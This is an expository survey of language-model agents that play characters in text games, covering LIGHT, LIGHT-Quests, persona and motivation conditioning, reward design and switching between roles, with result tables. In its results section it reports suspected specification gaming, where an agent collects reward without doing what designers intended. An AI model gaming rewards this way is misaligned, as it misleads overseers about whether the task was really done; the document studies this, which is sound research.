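# Language-Model Agents That Play Characters: Conditioning on Identity and Goal, and Switching Between Roles

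## Playing a character in a text game

A language-model agent that plays a character reads a description of someone, such as a king or a thief, and then speaks and acts as that person would. The description, called a persona, is usually a few sentences on traits, history and habits. Many agents also get a motivation, which is a goal for the current episode stated in words, such as recovering a stolen egg. Conditioning an agent on a persona and a motivation means making its output depend on them. Text games are convenient for studying whether this works because everything the agent perceives and does is in language, and the game program can check the consequences of its actions.

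### Games with a score and games without one

A text adventure is a computer game in which the program prints a description of a place, the player types a short command, and the program prints what happened. Will Crowther released the first well-known one, *Colossal Cave Adventure*, in 1976. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) takes its sample exchange from a later game, Adam Cadre's *9:05*. The player is in a squalid bedroom when the phone rings. They type "Answer phone", and a furious voice asks why they have not yet left for a nine o'clock presentation.

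Most text adventures are puzzles with an ending, and a score marks the player's progress towards it. In *Zork I*, the commercial version of a 1977 game from MIT, the player explores an underground empire and puts its treasures in a trophy case, for a maximum of 350 points. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested chatbots on the game in early 2026, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and one of them, Claude Opus 5, has solved a ten-room adventure that a designer built as a private benchmark and describes in *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*. Readers can interpret these results without a theory of good play, because a score or an ending shows whether the player succeeded.

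Like a text adventure, a text role-playing game takes place in a world described in words, but the players speak and act as characters and there is no fixed path to victory. *Dungeons & Dragons* is a similar game played at a table. *Thespian* (Cui, Peng and Riedl, 2023) describes open-ended role-playing as keeping the difficulties of the text adventure but removing the reward the game supplies, leaving the question of whether the agent acts consistently with its character.

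A program can verify that a jewelled egg is in a trophy case, but it has no comparable way to verify that a thief behaved like a thief. A thief who returns a purse may be badly played, feel guilty, or have noticed the guard. Researchers can score the performance by asking human judges or by training a model to judge it, but the score is then somebody's opinion of the character, or a prediction of somebody's opinion, and two scorers may reasonably disagree.

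### The LIGHT world

Much of the work on this problem builds on LIGHT, a game world that Urbanek, Fan and colleagues at Facebook AI Research introduced in *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (2019). Crowdworkers wrote almost all of its content, including 663 locations, 3,462 objects and 1,755 characters (later papers count 1,775). Each character has a persona of three to five sentences, mostly in the first person. The gravedigger, for instance, would like "someone to talk to who isn't dead" and does low-paid work that others shun.

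Characters can get, drop, put, give, steal, wear, eat, drink, hug and hit, among other things. Each of these physical actions has conditions and an outcome. For example, a character must have a scepter to give it away, and the recipient then carries it. Hitting a character only informs them of the attack. There are also 22 emotes, such as *sigh*, *wink* and *ponder*. Emotes don't change the world, but nearby characters are notified and may respond.

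To collect examples of people playing these characters, the researchers placed pairs of crowdworkers in random locations and gave each person a character. The two took turns, and on each turn a player could say one thing and perform one action or emote. This produced 10,777 episodes.

In one of them, a king meets a servant in the main foyer of a castle, beside a bearskin rug. According to the personas, the servant is low-born, obeys without question, cannot read and has not seen family for a long time, while the king is brave, fearless and ruler of the whole empire. The king hands over his scepter to be polished, and the servant puts it in a small bucket. The king then hands over his crown because the jewels seem loose. The servant protests that they are not qualified, takes fright at the rug and drops the crown. The king laughs and explains that he killed the bear himself, and that everyone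 surely knows it had been stealing children. The servant did not know, because they never leave the castle walls, hear little and have not seen family in ages.

This is rather good playing. The missing family comes up naturally, and a hunting story shows the king's bravery. But the persona describes a servant who does what he is told without question, and this one objects to an order about the crown. That may be a lapse, or it may be just what a humble person would say when a king hands him the crown jewels. The world's rules don't settle which it is, since the crown is on the floor in either case.

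Urbanek and colleagues also report results that suggest a persona only loosely determines a move. They showed other people an episode up to some point and asked them to pick what the player had really done next. When choosing between the true utterance and 19 random ones, people were right 87.5 per cent of the time. They were right 62.0 per cent of the time for physical actions and only 27.0 per cent for emotes. The samples were small, between 165 and 217 turns, and the emote task was so hard that the researchers accepted any worker who got two of eight practice turns right. Still, people who could see the persona, the place and the conversation often could not say what another person would do as the same character, so an agent that departs from the recorded move has not necessarily played badly.

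### The character as an input to the policy

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, has a standard way to describe a text game. The state is everything that is true in the world at a given moment: the scepter is in the bucket, the servant holds the bucket. Players never see the state directly. They see an observation, which is the text that the game prints. An action is a command that may change the state, and a reward is a number that the agent receives afterwards; for *Zork* and its kin, Hausknecht and colleagues simply use the game's score. The name for the whole arrangement is a partially observable Markov decision process, which Cui and colleagues write as

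M = ⟨S, T, A, ω, O, R, γ⟩

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. T gives the probability of moving from one state to another after an action, ω the probability of an observation given the state, and R the reward. The last term, γ, sets how much distant rewards count relative to immediate ones.

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, and is usually a neural network. With a vocabulary of 700 words, the agent can choose from about 240 billion four-word commands. Hausknecht and colleagues suppose that a game might accept 100 million of these, and that perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment.

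For *Zork* this is all the apparatus one needs, because what counts as a good command depends on the situation and not on who is asking. In the castle foyer it depends on both. The king and the servant share a room and a conversation and ought to behave differently. So the policy of a role-playing agent has to take the character as an input too:

π(aₜ | p, m, c, hₜ)

This is the probability that the agent's next move is aₜ, which may be an action, an emote or an utterance, given the persona p, the motivation m, the setting c and the history hₜ of what the characters have said and done so far. LIGHT's models received these inputs as one long text, with a marker in front of each part. The input for the model playing the king described the foyer, the objects in it and the king's persona. It included the servant's name but not the servant's persona, much like what a human player would see. It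 included no motivation because the first version of LIGHT had none. *How to Motivate Your Dragon* (Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) added goals in words a year later.

The formula gives conditioning a precise meaning. An agent responds to its persona if changing p alone, with the motivation, setting and history held fixed, changes the probabilities of its moves. This condition is easy to meet, because the probabilities might change just because the new persona is longer or contains the word "sword". A useful test has to measure whether they shift towards what the new character would do, which again raises the problem of who decides what that is.

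### Copying people or earning rewards

There are two main ways to train such a policy. Imitation learning, also known as behavioural cloning, starts from records of human play and adjusts the network to give high probability to whatever the human did. In symbols, it maximises

Σ log π(aₜ* | p, m, c, hₜ)

where aₜ* is the human player's move at step t. The LIGHT episodes are material for this kind of training. Hausknecht and colleagues remark that LIGHT in its original form is not a sequential decision problem at all. It is a set of dialogues, and a model trained on it learns to predict the next line without ever living with the result.

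In reinforcement learning the agent plays for itself, and training maximises the reward it can expect over an episode:

E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The agent now meets the consequences of its choices. If it asks the king for the crown and the king refuses, it can learn to ask differently.

An agent trained by imitation learns what good playing is from records of people playing, and it picks up their habits too. The records cover only what those people did, so an agent in an unfamiliar situation has little to copy. Reinforcement learning can explore such situations, but someone has to write the reward, because a role-playing game does not provide one. Cui and colleagues, for example, reward a thief for stealing and for finding a hidden dagger, and an adventurer for putting on armour and killing monsters. An agent can steal and find the dagger in any order, for no discernible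 reason, and still earn the full reward for playing a thief. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained agents both ways on their goal-driven version of LIGHT, reinforcement learning did better, though the tests measured the same kinds of success that the agents trained this way had been rewarded for.

### Character agents and actor agents

Someone who wants both a king and a servant can train two agents, or one agent that plays either. Cui and colleagues call an agent of the former sort a character agent. It learns one character only, and "for all intents and purposes it is that character". An actor agent knows how to play several characters and takes direction from outside about which one to play. (The "actor" in actor-critic training, a common form of reinforcement learning, is something else: it is the part of the network that chooses actions, and "policy network" is a less confusing name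 for it.)

The comparison with the stage is older than this definition, and earlier researchers used it differently. In 2003, Riedl and Young's *Character-Focused Narrative Generation for Execution in Virtual Worlds* presented a story generator in which each "Actor" was an expert system on one character, and explicitly not the character itself. The Actor found behaviour that suited both the character and the plot. A moral character's library of actions, for example, might permit violence only against victims the character thought deserving. The Actor also left gaps, called cast calls, where other Actors could write in their own characters' parts.

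*Thespian* (Si, Marsella and Pynadath, 2005) gives every character in an interactive drama its own agent, with weighted goals and with beliefs about what the other characters will do. For instance, a young man in a village café starts with a weight of 0.5 on safety and 0.25 each on being likable and on following social norms. An author writes sample scripts, and the program tunes the weights until the young man's preferred actions match them.

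*From Synthetic Characters to Virtual Actors* (Louchart and Aylett, 2007) treats a character as an actor when it considers the effect of its performance. The agent shortlists actions that fit its role, then tests each one on a copy of its own emotional state, as if someone else were doing the action to it. It picks the action with the strongest emotional impact. A second version uses the emotions of everyone in the scene.

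All of these agents reason about something beyond the character's immediate wishes, such as the plot, other minds or the drama. But Cui and colleagues point out that none of them could represent a second character without retraining or reprogramming. Si and colleagues did the reverse, putting one character in several stories by moving characters between a language-training game and a Grimm fairy tale. A present-day chat model with a persona in its prompt counts as an actor agent on the newer definition, however well or badly it acts, because the same network will try to play any character the text describes.

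### What an agent can get wrong, and what a switch changes

An agent may sound like its character and still fail to be convincing. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing language agents, treats knowledge, language and behaviour as distinct things to reproduce. An agent playing the servant might say "yes, my lord" and then steal the crown, which is an error of behaviour. It might also humbly accept a letter and read it aloud, which is an error of knowledge, because this servant cannot read. Language models easily make this second kind of error because they are trained on a vast amount of text, and playing the servant well means not using most of what they learned. Famous figures pose the opposite difficulty, since a model playing Socrates needs facts about him that a short persona leaves out.

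Switching, or changing the character an agent plays, can also mean several things, which the policy formula helps distinguish. In a switch between games, the persona p changes and the history hₜ starts empty. For example, if the agent plays a thief in one game and an adventurer in the next, its input in the second game includes nothing about the thief.

When an agent switches roles within one conversation, p changes while hₜ stays. The agent must now speak as the king, but its earlier lines as the servant are still in its context. Because a language model predicts text from earlier text, it may keep speaking as the servant. Success at switching roles between games is therefore weak evidence that an agent can switch within a conversation.

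An agent may also have to play several characters at once, like a game master who voices both the king and the servant. A single model then plays them all from one shared history, though each character should know only part of it. If the king whispers a secret to his queen, the whisper is still in the model's input when it plays the servant, and it must answer as if the servant had not heard it.

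One view is that a written description is enough for all this. Putting the persona directly into the prompt is the predominant method, according to the survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024). Other researchers give each character its own learned component, such as a soft prompt, a vector of numbers learned in training that specifies the character in place of words. A third view is that the model keeps a default character whatever it reads, usually the helpful assistant in chat models, and that this character limits every role.

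## The view that a written character and goal are enough

One network that takes the persona and motivation as text can play all of LIGHT's characters and any new ones, which avoids the tedium of training a separate network for each. Users can add or change a character by writing or editing a few sentences.

Besides being convenient, a written persona makes use of what the network has already learned. A network trained on a great deal of text has learned about kings, servants and thieves, so the persona only has to pick out one of the many characters the network can already play. Descriptions can also be combined in new ways. A network that has learned from cowardly knights and ambitious cooks may be able to play an ambitious knight without having seen one, because it has learned what "ambitious" and "knight" each contribute. A component learned for a single character takes more work, since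 someone has to collect that character's lines and train on them first. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AdaMARP*, grant that models specialised to a few characters play them faithfully, but object that such models need retraining before they can play a character that a user has just made up.

If this view is right, playing a character depends largely on reading comprehension. Agents should play characters better as language models get better at reading, and a new description should be enough to produce new behaviour. The work on LIGHT gives the view a good deal of support. The most direct test would be to change only the description, but the LIGHT experiments rarely do this.

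### Picking the king's next line

Urbanek and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the recorded LIGHT games. A generative model produces its reply word by word, while a ranking model scores a list of candidate replies and returns the highest-scoring one.

Their Bi-Ranker is a ranking model built on BERT, a language model from 2018. It turns everything the king can perceive, along with his persona, into a list of 768 numbers, and it turns each candidate line into another such list. The score is the dot product of the two lists:

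score(x, y) = f(x) · g(y)

Here x is the context, y is a candidate line, and f and g are the networks that produce the lists. The dot product multiplies the lists position by position and adds the products. Training raises the score of the line the human player said above the scores of the alternatives.

The Cross-Ranker combines the context and the candidate into one text before scoring, so it can compare the candidate's words directly with the persona's. It predicted the recorded physical action 50.7 per cent of the time, against 42.5 per cent for the Bi-Ranker. But it is about 11,000 times slower at finding a line of dialogue, because it cannot process the candidates in advance.

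The Bi-Ranker picked the real line from 20 candidates 76.5 per cent of the time, while people did so 87.5 per cent of the time. Urbanek and colleagues also kept six types of location, including a frozen tundra and a city in the clouds, out of the training data, along with their characters. On games set in these places, the model's score fell to 70.5 per cent and the human score rose to 91.8. The model could evidently use descriptions of new people and places, though not nearly as well as a person.

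To see which parts of the context mattered, the researchers trained more versions of the Bi-Ranker, each on a different selection of inputs. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct choices on a set of games kept out of training:

| Input | Utterance | Physical action | Emote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 68.1 | 39.4 | 23.6 |
| Conversation and setting | 70.6 | 41.2 | 26.0 |
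| Conversation and persona | 73.3 | 41.0 | 26.5 |
| Everything | 76.0 | 38.7 | 25.1 |

In these first experiments, the written persona improved agents' speech more than their actions. Giving the model the persona as well as the conversation improved its choice of utterance by 5.2 points and its choice of physical action by 1.6. The second gain amounts to about 24 of the 1,518 physical actions in those games. With every input available, the model did slightly worse at physical actions than with the conversation alone. The researchers suggest this may be because it had so much text to attend to. Their generative model predicted the right action 12.3 per cent of the time both with and without the persona.

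Even the gain in speech may come from word overlap between personas and dialogue. For example, the persona of LIGHT's thief mentions stealing coal from the blacksmith, so someone playing the thief is more likely to bring up coal. A model can learn to prefer lines that share words with the persona without learning anything about how thieves behave.

Urbanek and colleagues also changed parts of the input by hand. When a friend asks a travelling food seller what brings him here, the model's reply at a fishmonger's stall is that people passing through drop delicious things. In the desert, the reply is that he has a terrible sense of direction and has been wandering in the heat on his way to market. The predicted action is to hand over wine when a servant asks for a drink, and water when a bear asks. The output changes sensibly with the text, but these examples vary the place or the other character.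 None gives the agent a different persona in the same scene.

### Getting someone else to smile

Prabhumoye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *I love your chain mail!*, gave LIGHT agents the goal of getting another character to perform a particular emote, such as smiling, or physical action, such as putting on chain mail. The agent could pursue this goal only by speaking, because it could not act.

At step t the agent's input was

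Oₜ = (D, Sₜ₋₁, g)

where D describes the scene and the agent's own persona, Sₜ₋₁ is everything said and done so far, and g is the action wanted from the partner. The goal was simply another labelled passage in the input text. The agent earned a reward of 1 if the partner did g and 0 otherwise, and had either one turn or three in which to manage it, depending on the experiment. The researchers took each goal from a recorded LIGHT game, picking something that the partner's human player had really done. This made the goal possible in the scene and reasonably natural for the partner.

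The partner was a model trained on the recorded games, and it stayed fixed while the agent learned. Two agents that learn together can develop a private code that still earns rewards, in which "lovely weather" means "put on your helmet". A fixed partner that responds to ordinary English encourages the agent to keep using ordinary English.

As a further precaution, Prabhumoye and colleagues let rewards change only a small part of the agent. They began with what they call an inverse model, trained by imitation to produce the line that came just before a given action. For example, if a cook said "You look cold, sire" and the king then put on a robe, the model learns to favour that line when the goal is for the king to put on a robe. They then built two agents on top of this model.

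One agent learned to choose a topic. The researchers had a program sort the training examples into clusters, 50 in one version, and these turned out to include prayer, asking favours, finding out prices and animal noises. Rewards taught the agent which topic to raise, and a separate network, which did not change, supplied a line on that topic. The other agent learned to choose among the K lines that the inverse model thought likeliest. It picked line i with probability

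π(uᵢ) = exp(tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ), where tᵢ = (A s + b) · vᵢ

Here s is a vector for the situation and the goal, vᵢ is a vector for the line, and only A and b change as the agent learns. Both agents achieved their goals more often than the inverse model did.

This is decent evidence that one network can take a goal as text and pursue it in conversation, across a wide range of scenes and characters. It is weaker evidence about playing a character, because the reward depends entirely on what the partner does. An agent playing a bishop gets the same reward whether it makes its partner laugh by mooing or by telling a joke. If the agent sounds like a bishop, that is mainly because it imitates lines from people who were trying to play their characters well.

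The goal was also a command with no reason attached. The agent might have to get the knight to put on chain mail, but it had no reason to want this, and a reason would normally connect a character's goal to its personality.

### The stolen egg

Ammanabrolu and colleagues supplied the reasons for characters' actions in LIGHT-Quests, a collection of 7,486 quests. For each quest, a crowdworker received a character, a setting and an action the character was about to take. The worker explained the action with a short motivation covering the next few minutes, a middle one covering hours or days, and a long one covering weeks or months. The worker also wrote a timeline of seven actions, with the given action in the middle.

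In the paper's main example, a dragon and a knight are on a cliff above a valley. The dragon's persona is that it lives in the mountains, enjoys hoarding treasure and terrorises the local people for fun. Its short motivation is to recover a stolen egg and punish the knight. The middle one is to return the golden egg to its hoard, and the long one is to build the largest hoard any dragon has had. In the timeline, the dragon flies in, takes the knight's armour and the egg, hits the knight, puts the egg on its back, eats the knight and goes home to the mountains.

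The instructions required motivations to suit the character, with the example that a princess would probably not fetch chocolate to sell sweets. This improves the quests, but it also makes persona and motivation overlap. Someone who knew only that the character wanted to build a record-breaking hoard could guess that it was a dragon.

People then played the quests against a model. A second model, the Dungeon Master, scored how well each of the human players' lines suited the context, and the players could act only after collecting enough points. The researchers kept 2,111 of these games, which average about eleven utterances and two actions.

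The person playing the dragon did it rather well. The dragon gives the knight ten seconds to amuse it with his story before it burns him alive, and takes the egg while he talks. When the knight protests that he would have handed the egg over if asked, the dragon finds it ridiculous to ask for its own property back, hits him, and sends its regards to the valley floor. The dragon's enjoyment of terrorising people comes from its persona and its pursuit of the egg comes from its motivation, and both affect what it says and does. A trained agent would have to play its character this well.

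### An agent that talks and acts

The agent that Ammanabrolu and colleagues built for these quests starts with an encoder, a network that turns the setting, persona, motivation and history into numbers. The rest of the agent works only from these numbers, so it can't use anything about the character that the encoder doesn't capture.

A module then selects whether the agent speaks or acts. The paper calls it a switch, but "speech-or-action selector" is a clearer name because the module doesn't change characters. It simply produces one action after every k utterances. In training, k matches the ratio of talk to action in the recorded game for that quest. In testing, it matches the average over games, so the agent acts at the same rate whatever its persona.

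When the researchers replaced this counting rule with an action at every third step in every quest, the best agent's success rate fell from 42.0% to 27.4%. Part of the agent's success depends on good timing, which the selector takes from records of human play, not from the character's description.

Once the selector has chosen, one of two policy networks takes over. One picks from 4,710 actions and the other from 22,672 utterances, all of them from the recorded games. Both learn with help from a critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The training compares what happened with what the critic expected:

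A(sₜ, aₜ) = E[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)] − V(sₜ)

V is the critic's estimate, the discount γ is 0.99, and A is the advantage of the chosen move. For example, suppose a witch needs a bucket and the critic's estimate is 0.2. She asks a fairy for it, the fairy hands it over, and the quest ends with a reward of 1. The advantage is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so training makes that request more likely in similar situations.

The two policy networks share one critic because talking can also achieve a physical goal, as when the witch spoke and the fairy moved the bucket. If the critic for speech were trained only on rewards for good dialogue, the agent could not learn that asking for things sometimes works.

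### Paying for words and deeds

The agent receives a reward of 1 when its act goal is achieved in the game world, whether by its own action or its partner's. It can also earn rewards for talking as the human player did. If the recorded conversation has n utterances, the agent receives 1/(2n) for using one of them, at most once per utterance. It receives another 1/(2n) when the Dungeon Master ranks its line among the k most likely for the context.

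Suppose that n is 5, so that each of these rewards is worth one tenth. An agent speaks three times, always with a line from the recording, and the Dungeon Master ranks two of the three in its top k. The speech reward is

3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5

If the agent also recovers the egg, its total is 1.5 before any discount for delay. An agent that used all five recorded lines, with all five in the top k, would earn 1.0 for speech, the same as it would earn by recovering the egg and saying nothing useful.

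The speech reward is the closest this system has to a reward for playing the character, because the person who produced the recorded lines had read the persona, but it rewards only that person's version of the dragon.

### How well the agents did

Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested the agents on 211 quests from recorded games that they had kept out of training, with one attempt per quest, and averaged over three runs. They compared encoders with different histories. One had no earlier training. Others had practised on Reddit conversations and common-sense statements, on LIGHT itself, or on everything at once. The encoder they call "Adaptive" had practised on the general material first and then on everything. The table gives the share of quests in which each agent met its goals:

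| Encoder's earlier training | Act goal | Speech goal | Both | Both, trained by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.418 | 0.118 | 0.103 | 0.0003 |
| General material | 0.146 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| LIGHT | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.093 |
| General and LIGHT together | 0.251 | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.115 |
| General, then everything (Adaptive) | 0.420 | 0.330 | 0.303 | 0.147 |

The best agent achieved its act goal in 42 per cent of quests. People achieved theirs in 60 per cent, even though they first had to earn the right to act by role-playing. The agent met both goals in 30.3 per cent of quests, compared with 14.7 per cent for its counterpart trained by imitation. It did this on new quests, using a single network for all the characters in the collection, which supports the view that text is enough.

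In the top row of the table, an encoder that began with no knowledge of English reached its act goal as often as the best one, and much more often than encoders already trained on LIGHT or Reddit. Earlier training helped more with choosing lines, where the best agent scored nearly three times as high as the one that started without it. If acting in character depended on understanding the description, one would expect an encoder that understood English better to act better too. The researchers suspect that the result is partly due to specification gaming, in which an agent collects the reward without doing what its designers intended.

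They also took abilities away from the best agent:

| What the agent could do | Act goal | Speech goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act and speak | 0.420 | 0.330 | 0.303 |
| Act only | 0.469 | – | – |
| Speak only | 0.040 | 0.341 | 0.030 |
| Speak only, with no reward for speech | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.041 |

An agent that could only speak had to persuade its partner to perform the required action, which is much harder than acting directly. It succeeded in about 4 per cent of quests. Without the reward for speech, its success rate rose to 6.7 per cent, but its speech score fell sharply. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that the lines that persuade a partner often do not sound natural. A human player faces the same tension, since a proud king might get the crown back sooner by begging for it.

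### A goal can succeed while the character fails

None of these figures directly measures whether the agent stayed in character. In one game that Ammanabrolu and colleagues print as an example of an agent meeting both goals, a queen wants to get to the large stone fireplace in the king's bedroom. She tells the royal dog that she is having turbulent thoughts about her faith and her morality. The dog wants to jump into the fire. She suggests that they go and sit by it instead, and then performs the command "get large stone fireplace", which in LIGHT means picking the fireplace up.

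In another, more impressive printed game, the agent plays a witch who needs a bucket, and it selects a line telling the fairy to hand it over "or I'll feed you to my cat". The line fits the witch's persona, which mentions a cat called Helix. The agent chose it from 22,672 human utterances, the total for all 2,111 recorded games, so the pool includes lines from the games kept back for testing. A person may have written this line while playing the same witch in the same quest. Finding it among thousands is an accomplishment, but the person who wrote it deserves most of the credit for the characterisation.

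Choosing from human-written lines also hides an agent's poor grasp of its persona. The lines are always fluent and usually suit some character in a fantasy world, but that may not be the character the agent is playing. Dialogue models trained on LIGHT do sometimes speak as if they were their partner.

The paper's appendix has a more direct test of the written goal. Models trained by imitation, without playing the game, had to pick the next action in a crowdworker's timeline from 100 candidates. The best encoder was right 41.7 per cent of the time with all three motivations and 16.0 per cent with none. The encoder without earlier training was right 23.3 and 11.3 per cent of the time. In an easier task, where any action from the timeline counted as correct, removing the motivations lowered accuracy by only about 7 points on average.

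The score also depended on which motivations the model received. The best encoder scored 16.8 per cent with only the middle and long motivations, hardly better than with none, and 22.5 per cent with only the short one. It scored far higher with all three, so the model could apparently combine an immediate goal with the purpose behind it.

So the motivation does affect predictions, but partly because many short motivations nearly name the action. A jester wants "to hug the butler to cheer him up", and the action is to hug the butler. An apprentice needs to get the tapestry to clean it, and the action is to get the tapestry. This overlap arose because the crowdworkers started from the action and wrote the reason afterwards. A model can do well on such examples by in effect following an instruction, which is easier than working out how a jester would respond to a sad butler.

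No experiment in the paper removes the persona or swaps it for another. Because the motivations already suit the characters, a network could perform almost as well without using the persona. Giving the dragon's motivation to a timid monk would be one way to test whether the network uses it. The monk would get the same reward for recovering the egg by hitting the knight as by pleading, but only pleading would reflect his persona. Researchers have since removed personas in other story worlds to see how much the characters' choices change.

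### From policy networks to a prompt

Today a large language model receives the persona and the motivation in its prompt and writes the whole turn itself, so an agent of this kind needs no selector, separate policy networks or stock of human lines. Xu and colleagues built a developed example of this approach in 2026.

Each of its characters has a profile much longer than a LIGHT persona. It covers identity and appearance, personality, speaking style, abilities and interests, social background, personal history and relationships. Each character also has a motivation for the current scene. One model, which the researchers call the Actor Model, plays everyone except the user's character. A turn for character k depends on

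π(aₜ | pₖ, mₖ, {pⱼ}, hₜ)

where pₖ and mₖ are that character's profile and motivation, {pⱼ} stands for the profiles of all the others, and hₜ is the history, which includes descriptions of the scene. This is nearly the formula for the LIGHT agents. The main difference is that a LIGHT player knew only the partner's name, whereas this model sees everyone's profile, which makes relationships easier to play and secrets harder to keep.

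A turn can mix four kinds of text in any order. Square brackets mark the character's thoughts, round brackets mark actions, angle brackets mark what happens in the surroundings, and speech has no marking. The servant with the crown could worry in silence, put down the scepter, hear a door bang and then speak, all in one turn. The same model writes the words and decides whether the character talks or acts, so a quiet character can stay silent. A second model, the Scene Manager, chooses who goes next, moves the story to a new place and introduces new characters. The Actor Model switches characters when it receives a prompt that begins with a different profile and motivation.

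Xu and colleagues tested this with 100 scenarios invented by a language model, so the model being tested could not rely on prior knowledge of a famous character. In each scenario, the model played the user in a 20-turn conversation. GPT-5-Chat rated its performance on twelve scales from 0 to 10, and was told to start from 5 and go higher only on explicit evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, averaged 9.27 and scored 9.94 for staying true to the character's identity and profile. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, averaged 8.37 with no special training for the task.

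These scores and some of the comparisons support the view that a description is enough. Training the small model on three earlier role-playing datasets made it worse, with averages of 6.61, 6.88 and 8.15. The researchers attribute this to differences in the older data's format and kind of conversation. Training on their own dataset of 22,425 conversations raised the average to 8.72. A basic prompt also mostly did slightly better than one with more detailed instructions on how to perform, and for Claude the averages were 9.35 and 9.27.

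The scores deserve some caution, however. GPT-5-Chat, the judge, also extracted from novels the conversations that make up part of the training data, so it may favour their style. Judges can also disagree widely, even on how well a model keeps to the rules of the format, which should be the easiest criterion to agree on. GPT-5-Chat gave GPT-4o-mini 9.60 on this criterion, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 5.75.

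One of the paper's main claims, that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new data beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8.89 to 8.07, appears to rest on an error. Gemini's row in the main results is identical to its row in the appendix where GPT-4o-mini was the judge. With GPT-5-Chat as the judge, the appendix gives Gemini 9.01, which is higher than the small model's score.

Human readers' comparisons are more reassuring about the training. Three people read pairs of conversations, one produced by the 7-billion-parameter model before this training and one after, and on average preferred the later version 80 per cent of the time. A model acting as judge, given different instructions, had preferred it 94 per cent of the time.

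Unlike the old LIGHT agents, this system has no game program to enforce the rules of the world. The Actor Model writes both the action and its effect on the surroundings. If it writes that the thief picks the lock and the door swings open, the other models continue the story with the door open. A character can therefore fulfill its motivation by acting cleverly or because the model wrote a convenient outcome.

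The experiments also always include the profile and motivation, and vary the training data, the judge and the surrounding instructions. A high identity score shows that the performance was consistent with the profile. Some of that consistency would probably remain if the profile were removed, because the opening scene and the other characters' remarks also indicate who is speaking and what they are likely to do.

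## The view that each character needs its own learned component

A network that plays every character stores what it learns about all of them in the same weights. If it is rewarded for stealing as a thief and for fighting as an adventurer, training in each role changes weights that the other also depends on, and the two characters may become less distinct. The proposed remedy is to give each character some parameters of its own, which change only while the agent practises that character.

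Another argument for learned components is that written descriptions leave out detail. A five-sentence persona can mention that a thief is nervous, but it probably won't convey how he talks when he is nervous. *Neeko* (Yu, Luo et al., 2024) argues that prompted models cannot mimic a character closely because they lack this kind of detail. A component trained on a thousand of the thief's scenes could learn habits missing from the description.

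Researchers disagree about how much of the agent should be separate for each character. Some give each character only a soft prompt, and others give each one a whole network. The thespian agent, which Cui and colleagues built for LIGHT in 2023, keeps relatively little separate.

### How two rewards make one muddled character

Suppose that taking the donations from a church earns the thief 5 points and the adventurer nothing, and that an agent spends half its games as each. If nothing in its input identifies the character, the theft is worth on average

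½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5

points. This is better than nothing, so the agent learns to steal in every game. By the same reasoning it learns to kill the dragon in every game, and it ends up as one character who does both.

Cui and colleagues tested this on a hand-built map of 17 rooms. The map includes a tavern with a hidden dagger, a sermon hall with a donations box, an armoury, a troll's lair and a dragon with a captured knight. Each character has some rewards near the start. The path then forks into one branch with rewards only for the thief and another with rewards only for the adventurer. The game ends when the agent enters a particular clearing, which gives any character a small final reward. According to the workshop version of the paper, the thief can score at most 52 points and the adventurer 57.

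### Inside the thespian agent

The thespian agent extends KG-A2C, an earlier agent for text adventures that is not a large language model. At each step, KG-A2C reads four short texts: the room description, its inventory, its last command and the game's response. A recurrent network, which processes text piece by piece and keeps a running summary, turns these into a vector of numbers. The agent also records facts from what it has read, such as which objects are in which room, in a knowledge graph, and converts the graph into numbers too.

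A policy network uses all this to pick a verb template such as "take ___" and then an object to fill the gap. A critic estimates the value of each situation, as in the LIGHT-Quests agents.

Cui and colleagues made two changes. They gave each character a soft prompt, a vector that begins as random numbers, and joined it to the vector for the observation:

sᵢ = Wᵢᵀ [o ; pᵢ]

Here o is the observation, pᵢ is the soft prompt for character i, the square brackets denote concatenation, and W holds trainable weights. The result, sᵢ, is the agent's internal representation of the situation from that character's point of view. The researchers compare the soft prompt to the instruction "I am in state x and I am a Thief".

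They also changed the output. An ordinary agent produces one list of scores for the possible actions, but the thespian agent produces a separate list and value estimate for each character. In a dungeon with a skeleton, it scores "hit skeleton" and "pickpocket skeleton" once for the thief and once for the adventurer. It then converts the current character's scores into probabilities and draws an action from them.

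During training, the agent plays two games as the thief, with the thief's soft prompt and rewards, then two as the adventurer, and so on for 10,000 games. Each correction passes back only through the scores and the value estimate that the agent used. A game as the thief therefore does not change the adventurer's output layer, although both characters share the parts of the network that process the room description and build the graph.

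### The thief and the adventurer

The researchers kept the version of the agent that did best in 20 test games, and then ran it for 100 games with each soft prompt. The table gives the average percentage of each character's available score, and compares the thespian agent with the unmodified KG-A2C:

| Agent | Thief score | Adventurer score | Steps per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-A2C, thief rewards only | 93.2 | 3.8 | 24.7 |
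| KG-A2C, adventurer rewards only | 3.8 | 99.3 | 33.4 |
| KG-A2C, both sets of rewards | 88.2 | 68.6 | 33.1 |
| Thespian, thief prompt | 92.9 | 3.8 | 22.1 |
| Thespian, adventurer prompt | 4.3 | 99.1 | 32.2 |
| Thespian, random prompt | 10.7 | 72.7 | 26.5 |

One thespian agent plays each character about as well as a separate agent trained only on that character, and it keeps the characters' behaviour separate. The scores of 3.8 and 4.3 per cent did not vary from game to game, so they are probably just the reward for reaching the exit, and the agent playing the thief ignored the adventurer's opportunities. The thespian agent settled on this behaviour after about 4,000 games. The unmodified agent with both sets of rewards was still struggling after 10,000, and it pursued every reward regardless of which character it was playing.

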